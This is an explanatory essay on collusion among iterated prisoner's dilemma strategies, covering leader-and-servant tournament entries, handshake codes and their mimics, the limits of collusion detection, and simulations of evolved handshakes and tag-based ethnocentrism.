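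Slany and Kienreich do not discuss two further effects of the code they print. When two Hitmen meet, each opens with a defection where the Godfather would have cooperated, so each classifies the other as an outsider and both defect for the rest of the match. Southampton's servants, by contrast, cooperated with one another. The Godfather also defects once when it detects that its opponent is not a Hitman. Against a reciprocator that opens with cooperation, this happens in the second round, and grim trigger responds by defecting for the rest of the match. That may be one reason why the Graz leader scored 96,291 in 2004 while OmegaTitForTat, which the team had also entered separately, scored 100,604.

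The Graz team tried to win by submitting a similar leader, the Emperor, with more than 10,000 separately named clones as servants, but the organisers admitted only one of the clones. Slany and Kienreich calculated that with 100 more servants, their leader would have scored 196,291 to Southampton's 137,057, and with 10,000 more, 10,096,291 to 2,117,057. They describe the second margin as 800%, but their figures give a ratio of 4.8. Each extra servant brings its leader 5 points a round and everyone else 1, so no number of servants could raise the ratio above 5.

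### Groups of equals and groups with an emperor

Slany and Kienreich classify groups by how members treat one another and how they treat outsiders. In a democracy, all members are equal and always cooperate with one another. In an empire, the members are servants who cooperate with one another and with a leader, the emperor, who defects against them. A group at peace reciprocates with outsiders, while a group at war defects against them, except for the emperor, who stays on good terms with outsiders. A democracy at war is the simplest colluding group. The Southampton team was an empire at war, and so was CosaNostra, apart from the Hitmen's defections against each other.

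To compare the types, Slany and Kienreich assume that matches are long enough for recognition to cost almost nothing. They also assume that outsiders are reciprocators, who earn R with each other and P against anyone who attacks them. Suppose that m of the n players belong to a democracy at war. Adding up one round against every player, including a copy of itself, each player scores:

- member: Rm + P(n − m)
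- outsider: R(n − m) + Pm

A member's score minus an outsider's is (R − P)(2m − n). Since R is greater than P, members lead only if m > n/2, whatever the exact payoffs. Each player gets R from its own side and P from the other, so players on the larger side score more.

An emperor escapes this limit. It gets R from each outsider and T from each of its m servants, for a total of R(n − m) + Tm. Outsiders score R(n − m) + Pm, as before. The emperor therefore leads by (T − P)m, which is positive even with one servant. These are the scores in a field of 100 players, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

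| Members or servants at war | Member of a democracy | Outsider | Emperor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 140 | 260 | 340 |
| 40 | 180 | 220 | 380 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 60 | 220 | 180 | 420 |

If a democracy makes peace, everyone scores 300. If a democracy of 40 goes to war, each member scores 120 less than that, and the group still ranks below the outsiders. With 60 members it ranks above them, but each member scores 80 less than under peace. In these long matches, war never raises the members' own scores, so a majority can gain only rank from it.

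Slany and Kienreich also compare a peaceful democracy with a warring one of the same size. The peaceful group scores the same as the other players outside the warring group. If the field includes any other players, each group makes up less than half of it, so the peaceful group scores higher than the warring one.

War on outsiders doesn't lower an emperor's score. An emperor with 20 servants scores 340 whether or not they attack outsiders. Outsiders score 300 if the servants are peaceful and 260 if they are not, so war doubles the emperor's lead from 40 to 80 without raising its own score. Slany and Kienreich point out that the servants bear the outsiders' retaliation, and compare the emperor to real emperors and Mafia bosses.

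This immunity depends on outsiders judging each player by its own conduct. If they instead defected against the emperor because of what its servants had done, the emperor would score Tm + P(n − m), and would lead only if (T − P)m > (R − P)(n − m). With the usual payoffs, that requires servants to make up more than a third of the field. Under collective punishment, the emperor's group would therefore also need a minimum size, though outsiders would first have to find out which player the servants were helping.

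Servants can also make up for an emperor's poor play against outsiders. Suppose the best ordinary strategy averages A against outsiders and the emperor averages only B. If the servants are peaceful toward outsiders, the emperor leads when their share of the field exceeds (A − B)/(T − B). If they are hostile, the required share falls to (A − B)/(T − B − P + A). With A = 3 and B = 2.5, peaceful servants must make up more than a fifth of the field, and hostile servants more than a ninth. Small differences in skill matter even less between two warring empires. In Slany and Kienreich's example, one emperor averages 2.6 against outsiders and has 20 servants in a field of 100. A rival that averages 2.5 can overtake it with 22 servants.

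A warring democracy can beat an emperor too, if it has more members than half the field plus half the number of the emperor's servants. Against an emperor with 20 servants in a field of 100, it needs at least 61 members. Slany and Kienreich say that it needs more than twice as many members as the emperor has servants, which would be at least 41 here, but their formula holds only when the two groups make up the whole field.

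Southampton's 112 programs were the smallest possible majority of the 223 entries in 2004. Slany and Kienreich first found this suspicious, then decided it was probably a coincidence. The Southampton entries were a set of empires, so they did not need a majority to put a leader in first place.

### When players meet only a few times

Slany and Kienreich consider only long matches. The following extension to short ones is a new calculation and does not come from their chapter. Suppose members of a warring democracy recognise each other at no cost, all outsiders play tit-for-tat, and each match lasts L rounds. A member still earns R in every round with a fellow member. Against an outsider it earns T in the first round and P afterwards, while the outsider earns S and then P. If the group's share of the population is p, the average scores per match are:

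- member: pRL + (1 − p)(T + (L − 1)P)
- outsider: (1 − p)RL + p(S + (L − 1)P)

Setting these equal gives the break-even share. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, give a general formula for two competing strategies. If strategy A scores a against itself and b against B, and B scores c against A and d against itself, the two do equally well when A's share is (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). For a colluding group and tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this becomes

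p = (2L − 4)/(4L − 3).

Players who always defect, even against each other, face a much higher threshold:

| Rounds in a match | Break-even share of a colluding group | Break-even share of players who always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

In a ten-round match, plain defectors need 94% of the population to outscore tit-for-tat, while colluders need 43%. Both treat outsiders the same way, so the difference comes entirely from cooperation inside the group. This fits the finding in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1997) that purely defecting strategies need the largest share of a population to be stable. The colluders' threshold of one half in long matches also agrees with the paper's limit of one half for resisting invaders.

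Short matches help the group because they leave little time for retaliation. A member that defects against a tit-for-tat player for 200 rounds earns 204 points instead of the 600 it would have earned by cooperating. Over three rounds it earns 7 instead of 9. That loss is small enough that a group with less than a quarter of the population can make up for it by holding each outsider to 2 points in the same match. Over two rounds the member earns 6 whether it defects or cooperates, and defecting leaves the outsider with 1.

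A small clique can do better than the trusting strangers around it if they rarely meet twice, but among neighbours who deal with each other hundreds of times, it would need to make up half the population. The two-round threshold is equivalent to the patience condition for grim trigger, because δ = 0.5 gives an average of two rounds and the formula for p works for average lengths as well as fixed ones.

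Even so, members gain only rank by attacking tit-for-tat players, unless they meet them just once, when defecting earns 5 instead of 3.

If higher-scoring strategies spread, the break-even share is a tipping point. A smaller group shrinks and a larger one takes over. In a finite population, though, a smaller group can grow past that point by luck. Nowak and colleagues consider one player with a new strategy in a population of N. If the strategy made no difference to reproduction, the player's descendants would take over 1 time in N. In a large population where payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, they take over more often than that if the tipping point is below one third.

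This rule, applied to the formula above, favours a lone colluder in matches of four rounds or fewer. It also favours a lone tit-for-tat player among always-defectors in matches of more than three rounds. In matches of exactly four rounds, selection therefore helps tit-for-tat replace always-defect, and then helps colluders replace tit-for-tat.

All these figures assume that members can recognise each other without using up moves, which they usually can't in short matches. A handshake of seven moves, the best length for Southampton without noise, does not fit into a match of five rounds. The low thresholds apply to groups whose members can recognise each other before play begins, by a visible mark or because they already know one another. The figures also assume that outsiders don't learn from each other's experience. If victims warn the next person, a member's many short matches become, in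 effect, one long match against all outsiders, and the break-even share rises again.

### A disguised entry and an innocent winner

In 2004 Slany and Kienreich tested whether the organisers would notice a disguised entry. They invented a Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, and used his name to submit a leader called LORD and a servant called PEON that cooperated, somewhat imperfectly, with CosaNostra. They wrote his email with typing errors, a few grammatical mistakes and careless formatting, and sent it from a free account hosted in Romania. The email asked for as many copies of PEON as possible. The organisers accepted both programs but allowed only one copy of PEON. LORD finished fifth in the 2005 league without noise, apparently still undetected.

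The two had prepared other invented entrants, but did not use them because an organiser had indicated that open teams would be welcome. A colluder might not need false identities anyway. Slany taught 750 computer science students a year, and notes that in theory they could all have been persuaded to take part.

Slany and Kienreich then wrongly suspected another entrant, Li, of using helper programs. In the 2005 league that allowed only one program per entrant, Li's APavlov beat OmegaTitForTat by 1.2%. The margin was so small that they examined the results for signs of help. At the bottom of the table they found three programs that had scored lower than a program that moved at random, which seemed too bad to be accidental. Two of them, TCO3 and ALT, behaved like servants. After seven rounds of mixed moves against APavlov, they cooperated steadily while APavlov defected. They never did this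 against ordinary tit-for-tat.

But the same two programs also ended up cooperating with OmegaTitForTat while it defected. Slany and Kienreich knew they had made no arrangement with anyone, so they concluded that APavlov most likely had no arrangement either. APavlov and OmegaTitForTat are both designed to correct mistakes in play, and their moves had probably set off a switch to cooperation in the other two by chance. If those two were Hitmen, in CosaNostra's terms, then APavlov and OmegaTitForTat had taken over Hitmen that belonged to someone else.

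APavlov's code supports this explanation. The version in Axelrod, a software library of prisoner's dilemma strategies, plays tit-for-tat for six rounds and then sorts its opponent into one of five classes, such as cooperative, always-defect or random. It contains no test for partners. TCO3's first six moves fit none of the other patterns, so the program classes it as random and defects from the seventh round, as APavlov did in the tournament. If TCO3 then kept cooperating, the library's version would reclassify it as cooperative after 18 rounds and start cooperating too, whereas a leader with a servant would have kept defecting.

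The suspicion had some basis, since Li had entered a leader with 19 servants in that year's noisy league. But the evidence was a coincidence that Slany and Kienreich found by going through the moves in search of one after a narrow defeat. A league of 50 programs contains 1,225 pairs, and some of them are bound to look strange.

### What a proof of undecidability leaves open

Slany and Kienreich conclude more broadly from this episode that collusion is essentially undetectable when simple sequences of moves can trigger exploitable behaviour. To support this, they prove a result about a simplified question, for programs whose source code is fully known. The question is whether, given two numbers i and j, one program will defect for j rounds in a row while the other cooperates, after the first i rounds. They prove that no general procedure can answer this for every pair of programs.

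The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Take any program M, and build two players from it:

- The first player runs M before making any move. If M ever stops, the player cooperates for i rounds and then defects for j rounds.
- The second player simply cooperates for i + j rounds.

The two meet the definition of collusion exactly when M stops. A perfect collusion detector could therefore be used to determine, for every M, whether M stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect detector.

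The difficulty arises only because a player may compute forever without moving. A tournament can exclude such players with a time limit. If both programs are deterministic and must move within, say, a second, the organiser can answer the question for any i and j by running i + j rounds.

Even a match without a fixed end can be manageable if the programs have limited memory. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* studies players that are finite automata. Each has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the others' moves determine its next state. Two deterministic automata with 100 states each have at most 10,000 combinations of states, so within 10,000 rounds they must return to an earlier combination. Their play repeats from then on, so an organiser who has watched 10,000 rounds has seen everything the pair will do.

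When the code is secret or the players are human, observers can still test the players' moves statistically. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to enforce cooperation. The players agree on the probabilities with which each will choose its moves, but they can see only the moves. After every round they test whether each player's record still fits the agreement, and once the evidence against someone is strong enough, everyone switches permanently to punishment. The test limits the risk of ever punishing innocent players, however long the game lasts. It detects any large enough deviation in a finite time on average. Very small deviations can go undetected, but the cheat gains very little from them.

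This version covers only cheats who deviate in the same way throughout. A second version by Capitaine and colleagues tests separate blocks of rounds and deters every kind of deviation, but it does not limit the risk of wrongful punishment over the whole game. In both versions the players have agreed on what honest play should look like, whereas tournament organisers have no such agreement to test against.

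Testing more players also raises the chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk at a chosen level, Capitaine and colleagues divide that level by the number of players and use the result as the error rate for each player's test. The problem is worse for collusion because the tests are run on pairs, and a league of 50 programs has 1,225 of them. If all the programs were honest and each test had a 5% error rate, about 61 pairs would look guilty. Keeping the risk of even one false accusation below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.00004 per pair, and therefore much longer records of play. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) similarly warns that a positive result from price data is evidence of collusion, not proof, although in its simulations a test with a 5% error rate detected two colluding firms once the sample was moderately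 large.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, detect collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in poker by measuring how much one player's moves reveal about another's. In rock-paper-scissors, honest opponents have good reason to be unpredictable, so a strong link between two players' moves is suspicious. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an honest reciprocator copies its partner, so the same measure might well misclassify two tit-for-tat players as colluders.

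*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (2013) instead looks for the advantage players give each other, without assuming a particular pattern of moves. Au's recalculation of the 2005 scores without some of the servants is similar. Measuring gains could still have made APavlov look suspicious, because it did profit from the two strange programs.

None of these methods shows why two players help each other. Slany and Kienreich accept that formal methods alone cannot settle what counts as collusion. Under their own definition, always-defect colludes with an unconditional cooperator even if strangers entered the two strategies. They also predicted that using evolutionary algorithms to breed new strategies would produce group cooperation without anyone intending it. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) later reported handshakes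 in programs that researchers had trained only to survive in a competing population.

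## Handshakes that evolved, and the mimics that threaten them

The tournament teams designed their handshakes, but a handshake can also arise by chance and spread because it earns its users higher payoffs. The economist Arthur Robson made this argument in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990) for games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, where a population can get stuck with one that has a lower payoff than another.

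In the stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate get 5 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one cooperates, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. When everyone defects, nobody gains by cooperating alone, although all would be better off if everyone switched.

Robson adds mutants, newcomers with a new strategy he called the secret handshake. They give a signal that doesn't lower their payoff and look for the same signal in others. They defect against anyone who doesn't give it, so they do no worse than the rest of the population, and they cooperate with one another. If mutants make up a share ε of the population, their average payoff is 1 + 4ε while everyone else gets 1, so their numbers grow until the whole population cooperates.

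*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) reviews two objections by other theorists. If the established players already use every available signal, the mutants have none left to set them apart. The established players may also respond to the signal in a way that lets them do better than the mutants.

### Mimics in a single encounter

In the stag hunt, mimics are no threat. A player who gives the signal and then defects gets 3 from a handshaker, and would have got 5 by cooperating. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it gets 5 instead of 3. These are the payoffs there, if the signal is free:

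| Player | Meets a handshaker | Meets a mimic | Meets a plain defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshaker | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mimic | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Handshakers can still invade a population of plain defectors, but mimics outscore handshakers whatever the proportions of the three types. Once the handshakers have gone, mimics score the same as plain defectors, or less if sending the signal lowers their payoff. A new group with a different signal can then restart the process.

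Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) analysed this cycle in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. As mutations become very rare, players cooperate half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. It generally did better when the payoff from mutual cooperation was much higher than from mutual defection, and when cheating a cooperator added little to the cheater's payoff. In some cases, though, a larger reward for cheating increased cooperation.

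Mimics do less damage if imitation greatly lowers their own payoff or often fails. Heller and Mohlin model players who see each other's preferences unless one is sophisticated enough to deceive the other, and sophistication lowers a player's payoff. Cooperation is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the payoff lost to extra sophistication divided by the probability that the deception works. If cheating a cooperator yields 5 and mutual cooperation yields 3, the gain is 2. Mimics that lose 0.5 to sophistication and succeed half the time can invade, because the ratio is only 1. At the same success rate, a loss of 1.5 raises the ratio to 3 and keeps them out.

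Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) found the same turnover of signals in simulations, reported in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. Their 1,800 simulated players had 100 signals to choose from, each with a fixed cost of up to 0.5. Each player met one random partner per generation. Players inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for which signals to reward with cooperation.

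In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived, but the most common result was one player cooperating and the other defecting. When a signal led others to cooperate, it spread and attracted exploiters, and new signals then replaced it. In the stag hunt, almost everyone came to cooperate, and the population settled on a few signals that barely reduced the sender's payoff.

Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to reproduce these results with a simple mathematical model based on population averages. The model worked for the stag hunt, but it could not sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unless it included correlations that arise when a signal is rare, when players inherit their signals and responses together, or when similar players live close to each other. Cooperation seems to need a group of players who, for a while, both send a signal and reward it.

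Living close together helps such groups. When Abolhasani and colleagues placed players on a 40 by 40 grid with four neighbours each, mutual cooperation became more common. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) likewise finds that free signals can sustain cooperation in one-shot games between neighbours.

That model included only four strategies. Its follow-up, *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), includes all eight. Each strategy specifies whether to signal and how to respond to each of the partner's two possible signals. Up to seven strategies coexisted, sometimes in mixtures that alternated over time. The follow-up also notes that in laboratory experiments, free signals raise cooperation at first, but the effect fades unless the same people meet repeatedly.

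### A handshake followed by retaliation

When the same players meet repeatedly, members of a group can punish mimics. *A strategy with novel evolutionary features for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Li and Kendall, 2009) introduced the collective strategy, which does this. It cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If the other player does the same, it cooperates until that player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. It defects against everyone else from the third round on. The members are all equal, with no leaders or servants.

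These are the row player's scores in a match of 200 rounds, calculated from the rules:

| Player | Against the collective strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective strategy | 598 | 206 | 199 |
| Tit-for-tat | 201 | 600 | 199 |
| Always-defect | 204 | 204 | 200 |

Li and Kendall compare strategies by their invasion barrier. *Evolutionary Game Theory and Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, 2013) defines this as the smallest cluster that can invade a population of another strategy. Going by the scores above, two group members can outscore a few hundred players who always defect, because each member earns 598 from the other. Among tit-for-tat players, the group needs to be about half the population, which is consistent with the break-even share for long matches.

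Li and Kendall report that the collective strategy helps cooperation evolve in some environments, and a population of defectors is probably one of them. But two tit-for-tat players would do just as well there. The handshake makes a difference only when some outsiders are willing to cooperate.

### How 164 strategies fared in small populations

The largest test of such groups is *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, by Vincent Knight and three colleagues. They took 164 strategies from the Axelrod library and let all 13,366 possible pairs compete in populations of 2 to 14 players.

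The competitions followed the Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a population of fixed size. At each step, every player plays a match against every other player. The program then picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. Without mutation, one of the two strategies eventually takes over, and a strategy's chance of doing so is its fixation probability. In a population of 14, a single newcomer that scores the same as the residents has about a 7% chance of taking over, which is the neutral rate.

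Knight and colleagues also used an evolutionary algorithm to train three new strategies, each a finite-state machine. The machines started as half the population, and the algorithm selected those most likely to take over against a set of 150 opponents.

Two of the machines evolved handshakes that nobody had programmed. The first, TF1, opens with two cooperations and a defection. It then cooperates with a partner that opens the same way, but retaliates if that partner defects later. The second, TF2, plays one cooperation and two defections against a copy of itself before settling into cooperation. Two older programs in the library, Fortress3 and Fortress4, have similar openings, and TF2 cooperates with them too.

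The table shows how these strategies did in populations of 14. Resistance is the average probability that 13 players using a strategy hold off one invader.

| Strategy | Opening handshake | Resistance | Rank for resistance | Rank as an invader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective strategy | Cooperate, defect | 0.9984 | 1 | 23 |
| TF1 | Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 0.9973 | 2 | 46 |
| TF2 | Cooperate, defect, defect | 0.9949 | 3 | 30 |
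| Handshake | Cooperate, defect | 0.9812 | 6 | 49 |
| TF3 | None | 0.9589 | 13 | 16 |

The best invader was a machine trained separately to score highly in tournaments. Starting as a single copy, it took over the population 21% of the time on average, about three times the neutral rate. Like the other leading invaders in the larger populations, it does not defect first. These strategies score well with the cooperative strangers around them, while a lone handshaker loses the strangers' cooperation and has no fellow member to make up for it.

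A handshake has to include a defection, because otherwise every cooperative program outside the group would pass. Defecting in the first round is risky, since some programs punish it especially harshly. That leaves defecting early, after one or two cooperations, as the collective strategy, TF1 and TF2 all do.

### Why groups keep others out more easily than they grow

The rank of 23rd is based on an average over very different opponents. The chance that one newcomer takes over is

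1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ₍N−1₎),

where γᵢ is a resident's total score divided by a newcomer's when there are i newcomers. With the 200-round scores above, a lone player of the collective strategy has about a 0.5% chance of taking over from 13 tit-for-tat players. At the start, each of them earns 2.8 times as much as the newcomer. Against 13 unconditional cooperators its chance is about 48%, because it earns 998 points from each of them.

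A lone tit-for-tat player also has only a 0.5% chance of taking over from 13 players of the collective strategy, so the two strategies are equally good at keeping each other out. Tit-for-tat cooperates with other cooperative newcomers, so they score as well as the residents and take over by luck 1 time in 14, whereas the collective strategy keeps their scores low by defecting against them. That probably explains much of the difference between the collective strategy's resistance of 0.9984 and the 0.9592 of grim trigger, which never defects first.

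Always-defect is hostile to cooperative newcomers too, but its players get only 1 a round from each other, and it ranked 102nd for resistance.

These differences appear only in populations of more than two players. With two players, a strategy only has to outscore its opponent, and the collective strategy ranked first as an invader, with always-defect second. Both ranked lower as invaders as the population grew, with always-defect falling to 101st. The collective strategy ranked first at resisting invasion at every population size.

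Knight and colleagues conclude that the training goal produced the handshakes, since the machines trained to maximise their score did not appear to have any. But the goal alone was not sufficient, because TF3 had the same goal as TF1 and TF2 and didn't evolve a handshake. TF3 had half as many states as the other two, and its training used a smaller population and 1% noise. The study measured fixation only without noise, so it doesn't show how well handshakes work in noisy matches.

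### Copying the code in a long match

A mimic can copy the collective strategy's opening and then defect from the third round on. It gets 4 points from the handshake, 5 from its first defection, and 1 in each of the remaining 197 rounds. The program called Handshake has the same opening but never retaliates after the opening, so the mimic can exploit it until the match ends.

| Members' response to betrayal | Mimic's score | Score of the member it betrays | Score of two honest members with each other |
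|---|---|---|---|
| Defect for the rest of the match | 206 | 201 | 598 |
| Keep cooperating | 994 | 4 | 598 |

Copying the code therefore does little harm to a group that retaliates. Over many rounds, the mimic earns about a third of what an honest member earns. In the n rounds after the handshake, the mimic earns 5 + (n − 1) and an honest member earns 3n, so the mimic does better only when n is 1.

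Mimics can break cooperation in groups whose members meet only once or don't retaliate. Servants, for example, don't retaliate against a false leader, which is why Southampton kept its leader's code separate.

Groups that retaliate may still lose that protection over time. Without mimics, Handshake and the collective strategy score the same with each other, so some members can stop retaliating without losing points. These members may become more common by chance, as unconditional cooperators can among tit-for-tat players. A mimic scores 994 against each of them and 206 against each member that still retaliates. Once about half the group has stopped retaliating, a mimic does better than an honest member, which scores 598. Mimics would then spread and displace honest members, although a single mimic could not have become established at the start.

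A player who knows the code could also use it without cheating anyone. Suppose it cooperates in the first round, defects in the second, and then cooperates with members. With an outsider, it also cooperates in the third round and does not retaliate for one defection in return. A tit-for-tat player then goes back to cooperating in the fourth round. The player using the code would earn 598 from a member and 599 from a tit-for-tat player, so it would outscore both in a population that mixed them. Members could not tell it from an ordinary member. As it spread, the group's hostility to outsiders would disappear while cooperation inside the group continued.

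The plan fails against grim trigger, which responds to the second-round defection by defecting for the rest of the game. It also depends on both sides playing without mistakes. After a failed handshake, TF2 can also sometimes restore cooperation with forgiving programs such as generous tit-for-tat, but it ends up defecting against nearly all other programs.

### Nine neighbours instead of half the population

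A group that needs half of a well-mixed population to succeed can do so with far fewer members if they live next to each other. In the spatial study by Li and colleagues, a leader-and-servant group started with 20% of the squares on a grid and eliminated tit-for-tat. The smallest cluster of the group that could survive among tit-for-tat players was a block of nine.

When a leader is at the centre of the block, all eight of its neighbours are members. Even if none of them are servants, the leader outscores every nearby tit-for-tat player in matches of at least 17 rounds. The other eight squares all border the centre, and each goes to the best scorer nearby, so the group keeps all nine. A leader at a corner has only three members next to it and always scores less than the tit-for-tat players around it, so the group can grow only from the sides.

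When the group started with half the grid, tit-for-tat disappeared after 13 generations. Two adjacent members were enough for the group to spread among players who always defect, provided matches lasted at least nine rounds. Starting with 20% of the squares, the group also defeated grim trigger, tit-for-two-tats, always-defect, unconditional cooperators and a program called Adaptive, each within 200 generations.

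None of these opponents knew the group's five-move code, so the simulations did not test the group against mimics. An especially damaging mimic could arise within the group. A leader that never became a servant could collect 5 points a round from servants for as long as it lived, and so could all its descendants. They should therefore replace the leaders that do become servants. The share of servants would then fall below the roughly 60% that the group needs to hold its border, and the group would shrink.

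### Mistakes and permanent retaliation

Permanent retaliation protects a group from mimics but makes cooperation between its members fragile when moves can go wrong. Suppose each move of the collective strategy has a 1% chance of error. Two members complete their two-move handshake 96% of the time. After that, the first accidental defection by either player ends their cooperation for good, so on average they cooperate for only about 48 of the remaining 198 rounds.

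Southampton's error-correcting codes made the handshake more reliable, but members also need a way to judge later moves. *The Art of War* (2014) presents a strategy called IP0, short for "information player", that judges its partner's whole record. In its first ten rounds with a new partner, it chooses the moves that should reveal the most about how that partner plays. It bases these choices on the match history, which both players know, so another IP0 player can predict them. These opening moves therefore also serve as a handshake, although they aren't fixed in advance.

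After each round, IP0 calculates how likely the partner's move was if the partner is another IP0, and divides that by how likely it was if the partner is an outsider. It adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total and treats the partner as a member while the total is positive, so one surprising move rarely changes the classification. IP0 also uses these totals to estimate how many IP0 players are in the population, and it chooses the policy towards outsiders that gives its group the largest lead at that size.

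This lets IP0 both invade and resist invasion, which Knight and colleagues found hard to combine. In populations of 100 with 5% noise, a lone IP0 player was more likely than a neutral newcomer to take over from each of the other test strategies, and none of them could invade a population of IP0. At 1% noise, its chance of displacing tit-for-tat was eight times the neutral rate. About half the time, ten IP0 players took over from 90 players who always defected, compared with a neutral rate of 10%. Generous tit-for-tat was an exception in tests without noise, where neither it nor IP0 could invade the other.

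*The Art of War* identifies mimicry as a possible weakness. A simplified version of the test shows how a mimic might profit. Suppose a true member defects by mistake 5% of the time and a typical outsider defects half the time. Each cooperation then adds ln(0.95/0.5), or 0.64, to the total, and each defection subtracts 2.3. A mimic that defected in a fifth of the rounds would keep the total rising and stay accepted. It would average 3.4 points a round, while the member it was cheating would average 2.4. A group that tolerates accidental defections therefore has to tolerate some cheating, unless it also checks how often each partner defects.

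### Passwords that drift

Some groups lose their handshake even when no mimic invades. Simon DeDeo and John Miller evolved simple machines that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and passed on their strategies with small random changes. In Nautilus' *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?*, DeDeo recounts that a single type of machine would take over for hundreds of generations and then suddenly collapse. He and Miller had expected tit-for-tat to succeed.

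The dominant machines began each match with a code, for example cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate, defect, cooperate. If the other machine played the same moves, the two eventually settled into permanent cooperation. If it deviated at all, the dominant machine defected for the rest of the match, even though this lowered its own score too. Tit-for-tat players died out along with all other outsiders. DeDeo and Miller called the codes shibboleths, after the word the Gileadites in the Book of Judges used to identify fleeing Ephraimites, who could not pronounce it.

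In the run that DeDeo describes, the first such machine took over around generation 300 and dominated until around generation 450. By then, copying errors had accumulated in its code until its descendants no longer recognised one another. They fought each other as they had fought outsiders, and cooperation stayed low until another machine took over with a new code. The population continued to alternate between domination by one machine and periods of low cooperation.

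It is not obvious why selection failed to remove the errors. A machine that made a wrong opening move would have been stuck in mutual defection with the whole population and should have left few descendants. The dangerous errors may have been ones that made no difference to play at first, such as a change in how a machine would respond to an opening it had not yet met. Those could spread until another error brought them into use.

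Knight and colleagues used a Moran process in which every copy was perfect, so a group's code could never change. The high resistance of TF1 and the collective strategy therefore does not show that they are safe from this kind of collapse.

A group could protect itself by accepting codes that are slightly wrong, as Southampton's programs did, but then outsiders would pass more often. If a group with a six-move code also accepted sequences with one wrong move, a random outsider's chance of passing would rise from 1.6% to 11%.

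## Simulated ethnocentrism: cooperation by visible mark

Players who meet only once cannot identify each other through a handshake of opening moves, but they can use a visible tag. In 2006 the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a simulation in which agents could favour others with the same tag but were not required to. The agents had no memory and could not retaliate, so reciprocity played no part. Even so, agents that cooperated only with their own group came to make up about three quarters of the population.

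### How the model works

The agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, so that every cell has four neighbours. Each agent has three inherited traits. The first is one of four colours, which serves as its tag. The second is the move it makes when it meets its own colour, and the third is the move it makes when it meets any other colour. The two moves combine into four strategies, shown here with their average shares at the end of a run:

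| Strategy | With its own colour | With other colours | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Cooperates | Defects | 76% |
| Humanitarian | Cooperates | Cooperates | 13% |
| Selfish | Defects | Defects | 9% |
| Traitorous | Defects | Cooperates | 2% |

The grid starts empty, and a run lasts 2,000 cycles. Each cycle has four stages:

1. A new agent with random traits arrives in a random empty cell.
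2. Every pair of neighbours plays one prisoner's dilemma. Each agent begins the cycle with a 12% chance of reproducing. Cooperating lowers that chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3.
3. In random order, the agents get their chance to reproduce. An offspring needs an empty cell next to its parent. It inherits all three traits, each with a 0.5% chance of mutating.
4. Each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

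In this game, an agent scores 3 points for defecting against a cooperator (T), 2 for mutual cooperation (R), 0 for mutual defection (P) and −1 for cooperating with a defector (S). Defecting only means refusing to help. Because nobody can retaliate, it is harder to explain why agents cooperate with anyone than why they might defect against outsiders.

### Cooperation with and without tags

*Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) compares the full model with three simpler versions. In two of them, agents meet at random and offspring can appear anywhere. The table gives the share of cooperative moves over the last 100 cycles, averaged over ten runs.

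| Version | Standard cost (1/3 of the benefit) | Doubled cost (2/3 of the benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixing, no tags | 5% | – |
| Random mixing, tags | 15% | – |
| Neighbours only, no tags | 75% | 14% |
| Neighbours only, tags | 74% | 56% |

At the standard cost of helping, tags make no real difference to how much neighbours cooperate, but they matter when the cost is high. Without tags, cooperators make up at least half the population only if the cost of helping is no more than 47% of the benefit. With tags, the limit rises to 78%.

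The result does not depend on the model's exact settings. When Hammond and Axelrod halved and doubled the width of the grid and the rates of immigration, mutation and death, ethnocentrics and humanitarians together always made up at least 83% of the population. Cooperation was 78% with two colours instead of four, and 69% when agents misjudged a neighbour's colour one time in ten. Cooperators also took over a grid that started full of selfish agents.

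### Why neighbours help each other

Offspring settle next to their parents, so a successful agent is soon surrounded by copies of itself. An ethnocentric agent with four such neighbours has a 20% chance of reproducing (12 + 4 × 2), compared with 12% for a selfish agent among its own copies.

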